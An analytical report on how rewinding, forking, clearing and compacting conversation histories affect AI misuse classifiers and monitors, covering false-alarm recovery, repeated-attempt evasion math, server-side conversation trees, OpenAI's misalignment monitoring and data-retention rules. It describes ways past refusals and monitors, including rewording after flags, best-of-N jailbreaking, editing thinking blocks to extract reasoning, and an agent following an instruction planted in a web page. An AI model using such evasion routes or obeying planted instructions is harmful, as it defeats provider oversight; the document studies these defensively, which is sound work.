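Users can give their side only by sending a report. Claude Code's feedback command can send Anthropic the transcript with a description of what happened, and a Usage Policy refusal includes identifiers that the user can quote to support. Anthropic says these reports help it narrow its safeguards. But a report doesn't unblock the session, so a busy developer has little reason to write one after a rewind has solved the problem. Developers who are often flagged have more to gain from applying for verified access. Anthropic aims to respond to applications within seven business days, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*.

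Some users cannot report through the tool. Anthropic's feedback service may not accept reports from organisations with custom data retention policies, presumably including those with zero data retention. If a report fails to send, the fallback is the public issue tracker on GitHub, where Anthropic warns users not to post code, transcripts or anything confidential. Customers with the strictest privacy arrangements may therefore be the least able to correct the classifier.

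The developer in the example would do best to report the error first and then rewind, which takes a few minutes and keeps 39 turns. A tool could make this more common by prompting anyone who rewinds past a refusal to say whether the flag was a mistake. People with something to hide would answer too, so Anthropic would have to treat the answers as leads for review.

### Where rewinding falls short

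A user can only rewind past the cause if they know where it is. In the firmware example, the large file is an obvious candidate, but a refusal usually comes with a category and doesn't identify the passage that triggered it. For users who can't identify the turn, Anthropic recommends clearing the session. They could also rewind further than necessary, but would lose more work.

There may be no single turn that caused the flag. According to the unofficial guide, the classifier becomes more sensitive as security vocabulary builds up over a session, until a sentence such as "flash the remaining boards" sets it off. If so, rewinding one turn would remove only the final trigger, and the next turn about fuses or boot keys could bring the flag back. The guide concludes that starting a fresh session is the only fix, whereas Anthropic recommends rewinding first. The guide is based on user reports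 rather than access to the classifier, so its explanation is a guess, although it fits a classifier that reads the whole conversation. Anthropic's advice probably works well when a single misleading file caused the flag and less well when the whole session is about security.

Long conversations make the search harder. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a thriller played out with Claude over more than six thousand messages. After the app compacted the chat, Claude could no longer recall recent scenes and reported that its attempts to look up the older text returned only "content redacted". EshAlora then learned that the chat carried a safety flag, which the app had not shown. This is one user's account, and it relies partly on what Claude said about its own tools. Still, a user who doesn't know about a flag has no reason to rewind, and in a chat this long would have thousands of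 messages to choose from.

The hidden safeguards that Anthropic first put on Fable 5 would have caused the same problem. Someone doing legitimate work would have seen only a worse answer, with no sign that an edit might help.

Rewinding does not help if the flag comes from the project material that Claude Code sends with its first request. There is no earlier turn to return to, and a new session in the same project loads the same material. The user has to change that material or use another model.

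Rewind is also unavailable in some ways of running Claude Code. In non-interactive mode, where a script starts Claude Code and collects the result, Anthropic recommends rephrasing the prompt in a new session and adds that another model may accept the request. A script that prepares boards overnight would stop at the flag, and the developer wouldn't see the refusal until morning. Anthropic's mobile app also doesn't support editing and retrying in cloud sessions, so those users have to switch models or move to a computer.

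Finally, the fourth board is still finished after the rewind. The agent prepared it with shell commands, and rewinding the conversation can't restore a burned fuse. But the agent's context now ends at turn 39, when only three boards were done. If the developer just types "continue with the next board", the agent may try to program the fourth one again. At best this wastes time, and on some hardware a second attempt with different settings could ruin the board. The developer can prevent it by stating in the new request that board four is complete. Automatic resets increase this risk because no person is there to notice what is missing from the agent's context.

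### Chats that Claude has ended

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a chat, but left users a way to return to the conversation. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations* reported that the models would end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed. The examples included requests for sexual content involving minors and for information that could enable large-scale violence.

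Once the model has ended a chat, the user can't send new messages in it, but they can start another immediately. They can also edit or retry an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic allowed this so that users wouldn't lose important long-running chats, according to *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gain ability to end harmful conversations*. Few people have probably needed it. In a test described in The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, the reporter tried to make the model end a chat, but it kept chatting.

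This precedent shows that Anthropic puts weight on preserving long conversations, but it is weak evidence of how the company weighs that against the risk of repeated attempts. Anthropic introduced the feature to protect the model's welfare, in case models have any. In its tests, Claude had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks and signs of apparent distress when users pressed for harmful content. Letting the user branch the conversation in another direction serves that purpose well, because it spares the model the abuse without making the user lose their chat. It would make less sense as a measure against misuse, because the user has by then asked repeatedly for something that the model refused.

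### The dispute over easy recovery

The main argument for easy recovery is that any penalty attached to a flag would fall mostly on honest users, because when misuse is rare, more than half of a fairly accurate classifier's flags can be mistakes. Easy recovery also makes strict monitoring more acceptable. Anthropic can run intentionally broad safeguards on its Fable models partly because a user who triggers a false alarm usually loses only a turn or has to use a weaker model for a while. If customers lost a week's work instead, they would press much harder for a looser classifier.

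Users who can't recover from a false alarm can also switch to another model. When Claude Code's safeguards stopped techtipsy's security review, the engineer finished it with an open-weight model, which Anthropic's monitors don't cover. Making recovery harder would probably lead more people to switch, including some whom Anthropic would want to monitor.

Claude Code gives the same advice to users whom the classifier flagged correctly, because the message appears automatically, before anyone has checked the flag. Rephrasing can help an honest developer explain a request better, but it can also help someone with bad intentions disguise one. Anthropic gives this advice even for flagged attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, a category in which it reports few false positives and offers no fallback model. In its error reference, it tells these users to reword the instruction and refers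 them to the rewind function.

Defenders of rewinding can answer that the reworded request still goes through the same classifier, which could catch it this time if it is still harmful. Anyone can also get a clean context by opening a new session. Removing the rewind function would therefore delay a determined attacker by a few minutes, while the firmware developer would lose 39 turns.

This answer is good but incomplete. An attacker may also have built up useful context, which a rewind preserves just as it does a developer's. More importantly, the classifier evaluates each new attempt without any record of the earlier ones. A person who saw a refused request followed by five rewordings would want to know more, but a monitor that reads only the current conversation has just the latest rewording, which looks like a first attempt.

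The objection is therefore much stronger where nobody tracks refusals. Anthropic already advises developers to monitor how often their software encounters refusals, to find problems in their prompts. A developer who kept the same count for each user could notice someone who repeatedly triggers the same refusal, without changing the rewind function.

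## What a monitor loses when the history is edited

A monitor assigns the current conversation *h* a score *s*(*h*), such as an estimated probability of misuse, and raises a flag if the score reaches some threshold. If the user edits the conversation into *h′*, the monitor computes *s*(*h′*) at the next request. A conversation-level monitor does not retain *h*, so the new score depends only on *h′*.

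Two users can arrive at the same *h′* even if one typed it from the start and the other typed it after the classifier refused a stronger request and they rewound. Because the texts are identical, a deterministic classifier gives them the same score. A randomized classifier might flag one user and pass the other, but the difference would be due to chance.

A better classifier would not change this, because the refusal isn't in the text it reads. Its developers could work out how often conversations like *h′* follow a refusal and build that rate into the score, but this would raise the score of the user who never had a refusal by the same amount.

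The argument holds only if the monitor has no access to any other record and the edit leaves no trace in *h′*. Either condition can fail. The provider may keep a count of refusals for each account, or the reworded request may include a phrase like "the safer version this time", which reveals that there was an earlier request.

### What goes missing

Suppose a user makes a request in turn 6 and the classifier flags it. The user rewinds to the end of turn 5 and rewords the request. The classifier flags the second and third wordings but not the fourth. The conversation now consists of turns 1 to 5 and the fourth wording, and the agent continues from there.

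The monitor loses the flagged content, which may have been the frankest statement of what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a disrupted operation in which a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score a radio station's staff. When Claude objected to the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and kept the scoring. A monitor that read only the relabelled scheme would have seen what looked like ordinary staff appraisal. Anthropic does not report that the operator removed the earlier exchange, but a rewind would have removed it.

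Editing the history also removes the sequence of attempts. Four successive wordings of a request might come from a developer who keeps adding facts about who owns the hardware, or from someone who removes one revealing word at a time. Both could end with the same sentence, and a monitor could distinguish them only by the order of the earlier versions.

The edit also breaks the link between branches. After a fork, each branch looks like a complete conversation, and if the user splits a job between them, neither contains all of it. A provider that stores the requests could reconnect the branches fairly easily because they begin with identical turns. Anthropic's fallback system already recognises a conversation by a hash of its opening, though it does so to save money.

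The common edits differ in how much they leave for a monitor to notice.

| Edit | What drops out of the monitor's input | Trace in the edited history |
|---|---|---|
| Rewind | Every turn after the chosen point | None |
| Fork | Whatever happens in the other branch | None |
| Change to an earlier message | The original wording | On recent Claude models, a mismatch with later thinking blocks |
| Tool-result clearing | The contents of old tool results | Placeholders |
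| Compaction | The original wording of the turns it covers | A summary |

The mismatch in the third row comes from Anthropic's check on edited histories, which makes each thinking block a small record inside the conversation. If a developer has the API drop blocks that fail this check, the response lists the dropped blocks. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to models from many companies, recommends that developers log this list to audit their own software.

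A rewind should pass the check, and so does simple compaction, according to OpenRouter. After compaction, the software sends only a summary and the new message, so there is no earlier thinking block to compare. The check therefore misses two of the most common edits and does little to help a monitor detect abandoned attempts.

Anthropic does check one thing outside the conversation. The API can omit a thinking block that came from another account if that account is no longer in good standing, and the account's standing can't be determined from the conversation text alone.

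A conversation history stored by the user's software can also contain turns that never happened, so a monitor may be reading a partly invented record.

### What the provider has already received

Removing a passage from the monitor's input does not delete it from the provider's logs. By the time the user rewinds, the provider has already scored the flagged request and may have stored it. Similarly, when the Claude apps automatically summarise earlier messages, Anthropic preserves the full chat history for paying users with code execution enabled.

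A flag can have consequences that no later edit will undo. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The classifier blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic was concerned enough to investigate further. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, routed their traffic through the United States to get around regional blocks, and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. If the researcher had deleted the refused request from the conversation, Anthropic would still have had the flag that started the investigation.

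Whether a stored request is useful depends on how quickly someone needs it. In the earlier example, a monitor without memory lets the fourth attempt through, but an investigator with the logs could reconstruct all four attempts a week later. A week may be too late to stop a three-hour intrusion, but it is soon enough to stop a weapons project that takes months.

Under zero data retention, if Anthropic keeps only the requests that were flagged, a reviewer would have the three wordings that were refused, but not the one that worked or the response the user eventually got.

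### Ten attempts against a good classifier

Suppose a classifier catches each harmful attempt with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If one user makes ten attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Those attempts also produce nine flags on average, but a monitor without memory treats each attempt as a separate conversation and can't connect the flags to the same user.

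| Attempts | At least one passes (90% caught) | Average flags | At least one passes (99% caught) | Average flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 27% | 2.7 | 3% | 2.97 |
| 5 | 41% | 4.5 | 5% | 4.95 |
| 10 | 65% | 9 | 10% | 9.9 |
| 20 | 88% | 18 | 18% | 19.8 |

The averages are for a user who makes every attempt. A user who stops at the first success, or after ten failures, would collect about 5.9 flags on average instead of nine, which is still far more than most honest users will ever collect.

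Keeping a record of flagged attempts can also prevent the user from succeeding. If the provider stops the user at the third flag, the user succeeds only if at least one of the first three attempts passes, which has a 27% chance. This cuts the user's chance of success by more than half, even though the classifier is no more accurate.

Independence is a simplification, and real attempts depart from it in both directions. If the user sends nearly the same text each time, the classifier will probably give nearly the same result. In the extreme case, it would catch all ten attempts from 90% of users and none from the rest. The chance that at least one attempt passes would then be 10%, but the average number of flags would still be nine, because it depends only on how often the classifier catches each attempt.

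By contrast, learning from each refusal raises a user's chance of success. Suppose the chance of being caught starts at 90% and falls by five percentage points with each rewording. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 98%. The average number of flags falls to 6.75, but the pattern would still be easy to find in a record of all the attempts.

The figure of 0.9 is plausible for openly malicious requests. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from one Iranian malware developer, although these were the model's own refusals and the sample may have been small. The same report describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the ones that worked to launch a larger campaign. Even a safeguard that caught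 99.9% of 12,000 attempts would let about 12 through, while producing nearly 12,000 flags.

### How much one rewind proves

Even if repeated attempts are informative, it would be a mistake to treat the first rewind after a flag as suspicious, as an invented example shows. Of 100,000 sessions, each with a different user, 100 belong to misusers and 99,900 to honest users. The classifier flags 80 of the misusers and 999 (1%) of the honest users. After the flag, 90% of the flagged misusers and 70% of the flagged honest users rewind. Later, 60% of the flagged misusers and 2% of the flagged honest users reach a third flag.

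| Group | Misusers | Honest users | Share who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged at least once | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| Flagged, then rewound | 72 | 699 | 9.3% |
| Flagged at least three times | 48 | 20 | 71% |

The first flag raises the probability that a user is a misuser from 0.1% to 7.4%. Learning that the flagged user rewound raises it only to 9.3%, so more than nine in ten flagged users who rewind are honest. A third flag raises it to about 71%.

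The difference comes from how common each behaviour is among misusers and honest users. The odds that a flagged user is a misuser start at 80 to 999. New evidence multiplies those odds by its rate among misusers divided by its rate among honest users. This multiplier is 90/70, or about 1.3, for a rewind and 60/2, or 30, for a third flag.

Honest users probably rewind often. Anthropic tells people to rewind after a refusal and also recommends it after a poor answer, because correcting the model in the same conversation leaves the failed attempt in the context, where it "can anchor later answers to it". In the forum thread *Getting request violated model provider acceptance policy*, the reply on Cursor's behalf also suggested rephrasing the prompt or splitting it into smaller parts, which a misuser might do too. The credit for retrying on another model is also available on Amazon's cloud service,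 according to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*.

The estimate for a third flag is less reliable because it depends heavily on the assumption that only 2% of flagged honest users get that far. If 20% did, the share of misusers at the third flag would fall from 71% to about 19%. Security researchers could easily have a rate that high, since one project may contain many passages that set off a classifier. The share would also fall to about 19% if there were 10 misusers in the 100,000 sessions instead of 100, with the other rates unchanged.

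A simple count of flags could also mislead, because a single file can cause several. A user who types "carry on" twice after the first flag can reach three, and Claude Code's automatic re-send can add to the count before the user has done anything. A provider would learn more by counting the different requests that drew a flag than by counting every refusal.

Even at 71%, 20 of the 68 people in the last row are honest. That would be too many for automatic bans, but people could manage to review 68 cases out of 100,000 sessions. A monitor without memory could not produce the list. Memory would not help with the 20 misusers whom the classifier never flagged, because they have no flags to count.

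### When software edits the history

Automatic clearing and compaction can remove the same kinds of evidence from a monitor's view, even when no one is trying to hide it. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, clearing reduces a request from 70,000 tokens to 25,000. A monitor that read only the shorter version would miss about 64% of the text.

Editing mostly removes tool output, where planted instructions are likely to be. Suppose an agent opens a web page containing a planted instruction and copies it onto its task list. Clearing later replaces the page with a placeholder. When the agent reaches the task, a monitor reading the trimmed context has an odd item on the list and no sign that an outsider put it there. The monitor might attribute the item to the user or treat it as an ordinary part of the job.

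Clearing can also remove the model's reasoning. Developers can have the API clear thinking blocks from earlier turns, and by default this setting keeps the reasoning from only one assistant turn. A monitor that uses the reasoning to judge what an agent is trying to do would have very little evidence if it read only the edited history.

Some material leaves the conversation but still influences the agent. When a developer combines clearing with Anthropic's memory tool, the model receives a warning as the conversation approaches the limit, so it can save important information to files first. A conversation-level monitor might not read that information again until the agent opens the file, perhaps many turns later.

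When compaction runs in the developer's own software, the developer has much control over the summary. Anthropic's default instruction is to include approaches that didn't work and why, so the summary might mention a refused request. But developers can write their own instruction or have a different model produce the summary. The developer may therefore have shaped the only account of their own conduct that the monitor reads.

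How much this matters depends on which version of the conversation the monitor reads. With server-side clearing, a classifier could score the full history, but Anthropic's documentation on clearing does not state whether its classifiers do. Anthropic says they cover everything the model reads, which leaves open whether they cover text the model no longer reads.

Checking the complete history would close most of the gap but make false alarms last longer. In the firmware example, the developer could continue on a less capable model after the blocklist triggered a flag. With clearing turned on, a placeholder might soon replace the blocklist, which could then no longer trigger a classifier that read the trimmed version. If the classifier read the full version, the blocklist would stay in its input for the rest of the session. Automatic editing thus produces the same conflict as rewinding, because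 it helps the honest user recover by removing the passage that a reviewer might want.

### Evidence from real misuse

Little public evidence shows that misusers rewind conversations to remove flags. Anthropic's September report covers seven areas of misuse, including hacking, surveillance and weapons development, and describes no such case.

Anthropic does describe people getting past refusals in other ways. In a Chinese surveillance operation, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user prompted it again and got guidance naming ten private citizens to target. Anthropic does not specify whether the user edited the refused message, sent another or opened a new session. The operators of a Malaysian election-manipulation platform negotiated milder wording after refusals. Safeguards also performed less consistently against the Iranian malware developer when the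 requests were spread over later, smaller sessions.

Others switched accounts or models. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. The platform in the chikungunya case used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Its developer built a test that failed if a prohibited prompt reached Claude.

The clearest evidence that misusers edit conversations comes from distillation. Anthropic explains that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by changing the text before a thinking block. Two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, used a related method, carrying encrypted reasoning into new sessions to recover it. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot's distillation campaign, and more than 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek's, though some may not have involved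 this method. These companies wanted training data and had no need to remove a monitor's flag, but their campaigns show that well-funded organisations will manipulate conversation histories on a large scale when they benefit from it.

The lack of documented rewinds is only weak evidence that people who misuse AI don't rewind conversations. Anthropic chose its cases because they were the most notable and novel, and going back one message is neither. An investigator would also have to connect the abandoned branch to the new one to see that a rewind had happened.

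Many misusers may also have had little need to rewind. Opening a new session is just as easy. In several of the reported cases, the model itself refused, and a user can argue with a refusal in the same conversation. Arguing is less likely to work against a classifier that rereads the whole conversation. Anthropic's strictest classifiers are on its Fable and Mythos models, and only one of the reported cases, a distillation campaign, involved those models. Rewinding may become more useful to misusers as stricter classifiers spread to other models.

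A provider that keeps its logs could replace the invented numbers above with real ones. It could count how often a refusal is followed by a request with the same opening but without the flagged turn, then check what share of the accounts sending such requests it later banned for misuse. Comparing that share with the ban rate for flagged users who didn't rewind would show whether a rewind is as weak a signal as in the example.

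## Keeping the conversation on the provider's server

With stateless requests, a provider that wants to know what a user abandoned has to compare logged requests to find which ones share an opening. It can avoid this by storing the conversation on its own server. The user's software then sends only a new message and an identifier, and the provider supplies the earlier turns to the model. The user can still rewind, and the provider has a direct record of it.

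### How server-side history works

OpenAI's Responses API, the interface it recommends for conversations, gives every reply an identifier. To continue a conversation, the software sends the next message with the identifier of the last reply, and the server retrieves the rest of the conversation. OpenAI stores each response for 30 days by default. Developers can also create a conversation object, which stores messages, tool calls and tool outputs under one identifier and has no 30-day limit.

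Google's *Interactions API* describes a similar system for Gemini, in which the server stores each exchange for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier, unless the developer opts out. Paying developers can choose 7, 14 or 28 days instead, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026).

The stored messages may not include everything the model reads. Google's server retrieves earlier inputs and outputs, but the developer must resend the standing instructions and the list of tools with each request. A developer can therefore change an agent's instructions halfway through a conversation without altering the stored messages, and a monitor would notice only by comparing the instructions from turn to turn.

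Server-side history is also optional. Developers can turn storage off with one setting, and OpenAI still lets them send a complete history of their own. The server has no earlier record to compare with that history, so the provider can't detect whether someone has removed a turn. A provider could prevent this by refusing histories that developers supply, but then developers couldn't bring over a conversation from another company's model or remove a password before continuing.

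### A tree of turns

The software can create two continuations of a conversation from the same earlier reply by sending two different messages with that reply's identifier. OpenAI calls this forking, and it works as long as the earlier reply is available.

A provider could build a rewind function on the same structure. The server would store the conversation as a tree, recording each turn's identifier, the identifier of the turn before it, its text, and any flags. A separate marker would show the user's current position. Sending a message adds a turn below the marker and moves the marker to it. Rewinding moves the marker to an earlier turn and deletes nothing. The model reads only the path from the first turn to the marker, so its context is the same as after a rewind in Claude Code.

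For the user whose request in turn 6 drew three flags before a fourth wording passed, turn 5 has four children in the tree. Three are flagged and have no turns after them, and the conversation continues from the fourth. A monitor with access to the tree can read all four wordings in order.

A tree also needs less storage than a log of stateless requests, because it stores each turn once, while the requests repeat earlier turns. In the five-turn session that the developer rewound to turn 3, the tree holds six turns, or 60,000 tokens at 10,000 tokens each. The log of the six requests holds 180,000 tokens.

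The classifier that blocks replies should score only the current path. If it also read abandoned branches, the firmware developer's blocklist would stay in its input after the rewind, and the session would remain stuck. A separate check would examine the whole tree and decide whether a person should review it. A rewind can lower the current path's score, but it cannot reduce the number of different flagged requests in the tree.

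OpenAI and Google present storage and branching as conveniences for developers. Neither company's guide to these interfaces mentions a monitor that reads abandoned branches.

### How far a flag should reach

A provider that stores a conversation as a tree has to decide whether a flag should block one branch, every branch from the same first turn (the root), or the whole account.

| What the flag blocks | What the firmware developer loses to a false alarm | What a misuser needs in order to try again |
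|---|---|---|
| One branch | Turn 40 | A rewind |
| All branches from the same root | The context of all 40 turns | A new conversation |
| The account | Every session | A new account |

Blocking only one branch of the conversation is what Claude Code does in practice today. This rule is the least disruptive to honest users, but on its own it does not address repeated attempts.

Blocking everything from the same root mainly burdens honest users, as removing the rewind function does. Among misusers, it only affects those who have also put work into a long conversation, and some of them could carry the useful parts into a new one.

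Blocking the account is much harder to get around, though one man in Anthropic's misuse report rotated through 29 accounts. But a block also makes each false alarm more harmful. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per turn, a developer who runs five sessions of 100 turns in a week has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if the checks are independent, and would probably lose the account within two weeks. An account may also belong to a company whose product serves thousands of people, all of whom would lose access because of one person's conversation.

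The provider can block only the flagged branch, so that an honest user can recover by rewinding, and still count the flag against the whole tree. The developer whose blocklist was misread once could keep working with a count of one, while a user who had three wordings of the same request refused would have a count of three. For the most serious categories, such as biological weapons, a provider might reasonably stop the whole tree at the first flag until someone has reviewed it, if false positives there are as rare as Anthropic reports.

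### OpenAI's misalignment monitoring

OpenAI has a monitor whose ability to stop a conversation depends on how the developer's software preserves context. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it accesses or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. It reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions. It mainly looks for the agent's mistakes, and OpenAI states that a flag does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed. The system covers the Astra models in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*.

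For developers, OpenAI describes three levels of coverage.

| Type of request | Does OpenAI monitor it? | Can OpenAI stop the conversation automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API with persisted reasoning, a WebSocket or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes, and it can send alerts | No |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

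Persisted reasoning, WebSockets and compaction each give OpenAI a way to recognise the next request as a continuation of the last. Persisted reasoning carries the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, a WebSocket keeps one connection open across many requests, and compaction leaves an encrypted summary in the conversation. A plain list of messages doesn't identify a continuation, because two unrelated conversations can begin alike and one conversation can return in edited form. OpenAI's list of these features leaves out a plain chain of stored replies, so keeping the history on its server may not be enough by itself to make automatic stops possible.

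OpenAI's two descriptions differ on the middle row. The help-centre article mentions monitoring in the Responses API only for requests that use one of the three mechanisms. The developer documentation says that requests using none of them are also monitored, but without the automatic stop.

Coverage therefore depends partly on a technical choice that the developer makes, often for reasons of cost or convenience. That is tolerable when the system protects developers from their own agents, because they benefit from being covered, but it would be a serious weakness in a monitor meant to catch misconduct by the developer.

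### Why a stop can come too late

The monitor works asynchronously, so it reviews the agent's work while the agent carries on. Suppose an agent runs a command every five seconds and the monitor takes 30 seconds to reach a verdict. If the first command deleted the wrong folder, the agent will have run about six more before the monitor flags the deletion. Waiting for a verdict before each command would prevent this, but it would add 100 minutes to a task of 200 commands.

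Delay also makes it important to recognise a conversation, because the request may be over by the time the verdict arrives, and OpenAI can then only refuse the next one. It can't halt a command that is already running on the developer's machine, and it warns that a stop does not undo earlier actions. Its alerts include a field showing whether it registered a block, but even a positive value does not confirm that the agent stopped.

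A misalignment stop returns an API error with its own code. OpenAI tells developers not to retry automatically, to keep the relevant identifiers, tool calls and records, and to have a person compare the agent's actions with the intended work. Anthropic, by contrast, recommends that software reset the context automatically after a classifier refusal. The difference makes sense because a misalignment stop may come after the agent has already acted, whereas a classifier refusal usually prevents the action. Resetting automatically after a misalignment stop would discard the conversation the operator needs to find any damage.

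### Continuing after a stop

When a monitor pauses a conversation in ChatGPT or Codex, the user can open the monitor's findings, compare them with what they asked for, and in some cases let the conversation continue. The monitor stays active and can pause the conversation again.

An approval button is a better way to recover from a false alarm than a rewind, because the flagged passage stays in the conversation and the agent remembers what it did. The firmware developer's agent would still know that board four was finished. The button works because the user is the best judge of what they meant. It wouldn't work for a misuse monitor, because a misuser would approve their own request.

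OpenAI provides no general way to resume a stopped conversation through the API, so a developer loses the whole thread after a false alarm unless they can fork from a reply that came before the problem. Neither of OpenAI's two pages on the system specifies whether this is allowed. A fork would save most of the work if the stop applies only to the latest branch, but if it applies to every branch from the same root, the developer has to start again from their own records.

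Customers with zero data retention are worse off. OpenAI cannot explain in detail what the monitor found in their requests, and they can't resume the chat even in products that normally allow it. The alert's reason field may also be empty. A company that chose the strictest privacy setting could therefore find that an overnight job had stopped and have only an identifier and a time to go on. It would have to search its own logs for the cause, and OpenAI warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history.

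### Recognising a conversation without its text

A provider can recognise a conversation without storing it, as Anthropic's fallback system does. The system sends later requests straight to the fallback model, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. To do this, Anthropic keeps only a hash and the model's name for about an hour, and matches them only within the same organisation.

Sticky routing exists to save the cost of repeated refusals, and it would be a poor basis for a misuse monitor. It doesn't count attempts or restrict the user, and a developer can return to the original model by leaving out the fallback setting. It also slightly reduces the evidence, because a turn sent directly to the fallback model never reaches the stricter model and so produces no refusal to count.

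A hash also recognises only exact copies, so changing even one character in the hashed opening makes the conversation look new. The effect of a rewind depends on how much of the conversation the hash covers, which Anthropic does not specify. If the hash includes the refused turn, rewinding past that turn brings back the original model. If it covers only the first few turns, every branch that shares those turns goes to the fallback model. Including the refused turn fits the purpose better, because only a conversation that still contains the refused passage is sure to be refused again.

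### What the providers keep

The main objection to keeping abandoned branches is privacy. People rewind to get rid of a password or a patient's details that they shouldn't have included, and a conversation tree keeps the text they wanted to remove. Retention periods vary by product as well as by company. The periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, its rules for its strongest models, the data guide for OpenAI's API, Google's *Abuse monitoring*, and Google's separate rules for its cloud platform.

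| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps | Deleted within 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Text for up to two years, risk scores for up to seven |
| Claude Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days by default | Longer during a safety investigation |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
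| Gemini API | 55 days | Google's staff may review them |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No routine logging for abuse | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Up to 30 days, in the customer's own environment | Staff may review them only under Google's standard online terms |

A provider may keep two copies of a conversation under different rules, one that lets the user continue it and one for detecting abuse. On Gemini's free tier, the first is kept for a day and the second for 55 days, so Google may still have an abandoned branch after the developer can no longer reopen it.

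Data retention also depends on the reseller. Google Cloud keeps logs of every prompt and response for up to 30 days when customers use Claude Fable or Mythos models, or OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra or Luna models. Customers can avoid this logging only if the model's developer grants them zero data retention.

### Stricter rules for the strongest models

Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule on June 9, 2026, with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under the rule. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the reason for the rule, which is that some attacks become visible only across several requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Repeated rewinding poses the same problem on a smaller scale. If a classifier catches 99% of attempts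 and the attempts are independent, it has an 87% chance of missing at least one of 200.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and the company logs each access.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses still objected to the rule and declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic had warned in a risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially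 if competitors did not follow.

OpenAI announced in August that it would keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models, with a new monitoring system to make up for the missing logs. By September, Anthropic had announced an arrangement in which the customer stores the data, and it offered eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable models until the arrangement was ready. Anthropic may well be right about the security value of the logs, but it couldn't keep a strict version of its retention rule for long while a competitor offered an alternative.

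OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models if it gives them written notice. It can then keep their content in encrypted logs that people may not read unless the law requires them to. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep the content that its classifiers flag and let staff review it.

Zero data retention also rules out the simplest kind of server-side tree. For customers who have it, OpenAI treats every request as one it must not store, and conversation objects aren't eligible for zero data retention. Google's opt-out has a similar effect, because a developer who turns storage off can't continue from an earlier identifier. A customer with either setting has to send the whole history with each request.

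### Deletion, erasure and court orders

A user who rewinds is asking for the model to stop reading a passage, not for the provider to delete it, so a tree can treat the two requests differently. If deletion took effect at once, someone misusing the model could rewind and then delete, and the tree would preserve evidence no better than a stateless list. Anthropic removes a deleted chat from the user's history immediately and from its storage within 30 days, which may leave time for a review. But the chat could be erased sooner, so an investigator can't count on having the full 30 days.

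Human review can cause conversations to be kept far longer than users expect. Google (2025) explained in its privacy notice for Gemini apps that deleting one's activity did not delete conversations that reviewers had already read or annotated. Google kept those for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Such records can help improve a product, but they are of little use for connecting one person's attempts.

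Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a legal right to have a company erase their personal data, for example when the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. There are exceptions, including for data needed to meet legal obligations or to handle legal claims. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists preventing fraud, illegal activity and misuse among its purposes, "including by monitoring any Content" on its platforms. A provider could therefore argue that it still needs a flagged branch after the user asks to have it erased. The argument is much weaker for a branch that no classifier flagged, and it weakens further as the months pass.

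Storing a conversation as a tree makes it possible but awkward to erase part of it. Suppose a user wants to remove a home address from turn 2. Every branch that starts later includes that turn, so deleting it would break them all. The server could instead blank the turn's text but keep its place in the tree and any flag on it, so the monitor would still have the conversation's structure.

Courts can override a company's deletion policy. In 2025, in The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention because it never stored their data. The duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved.

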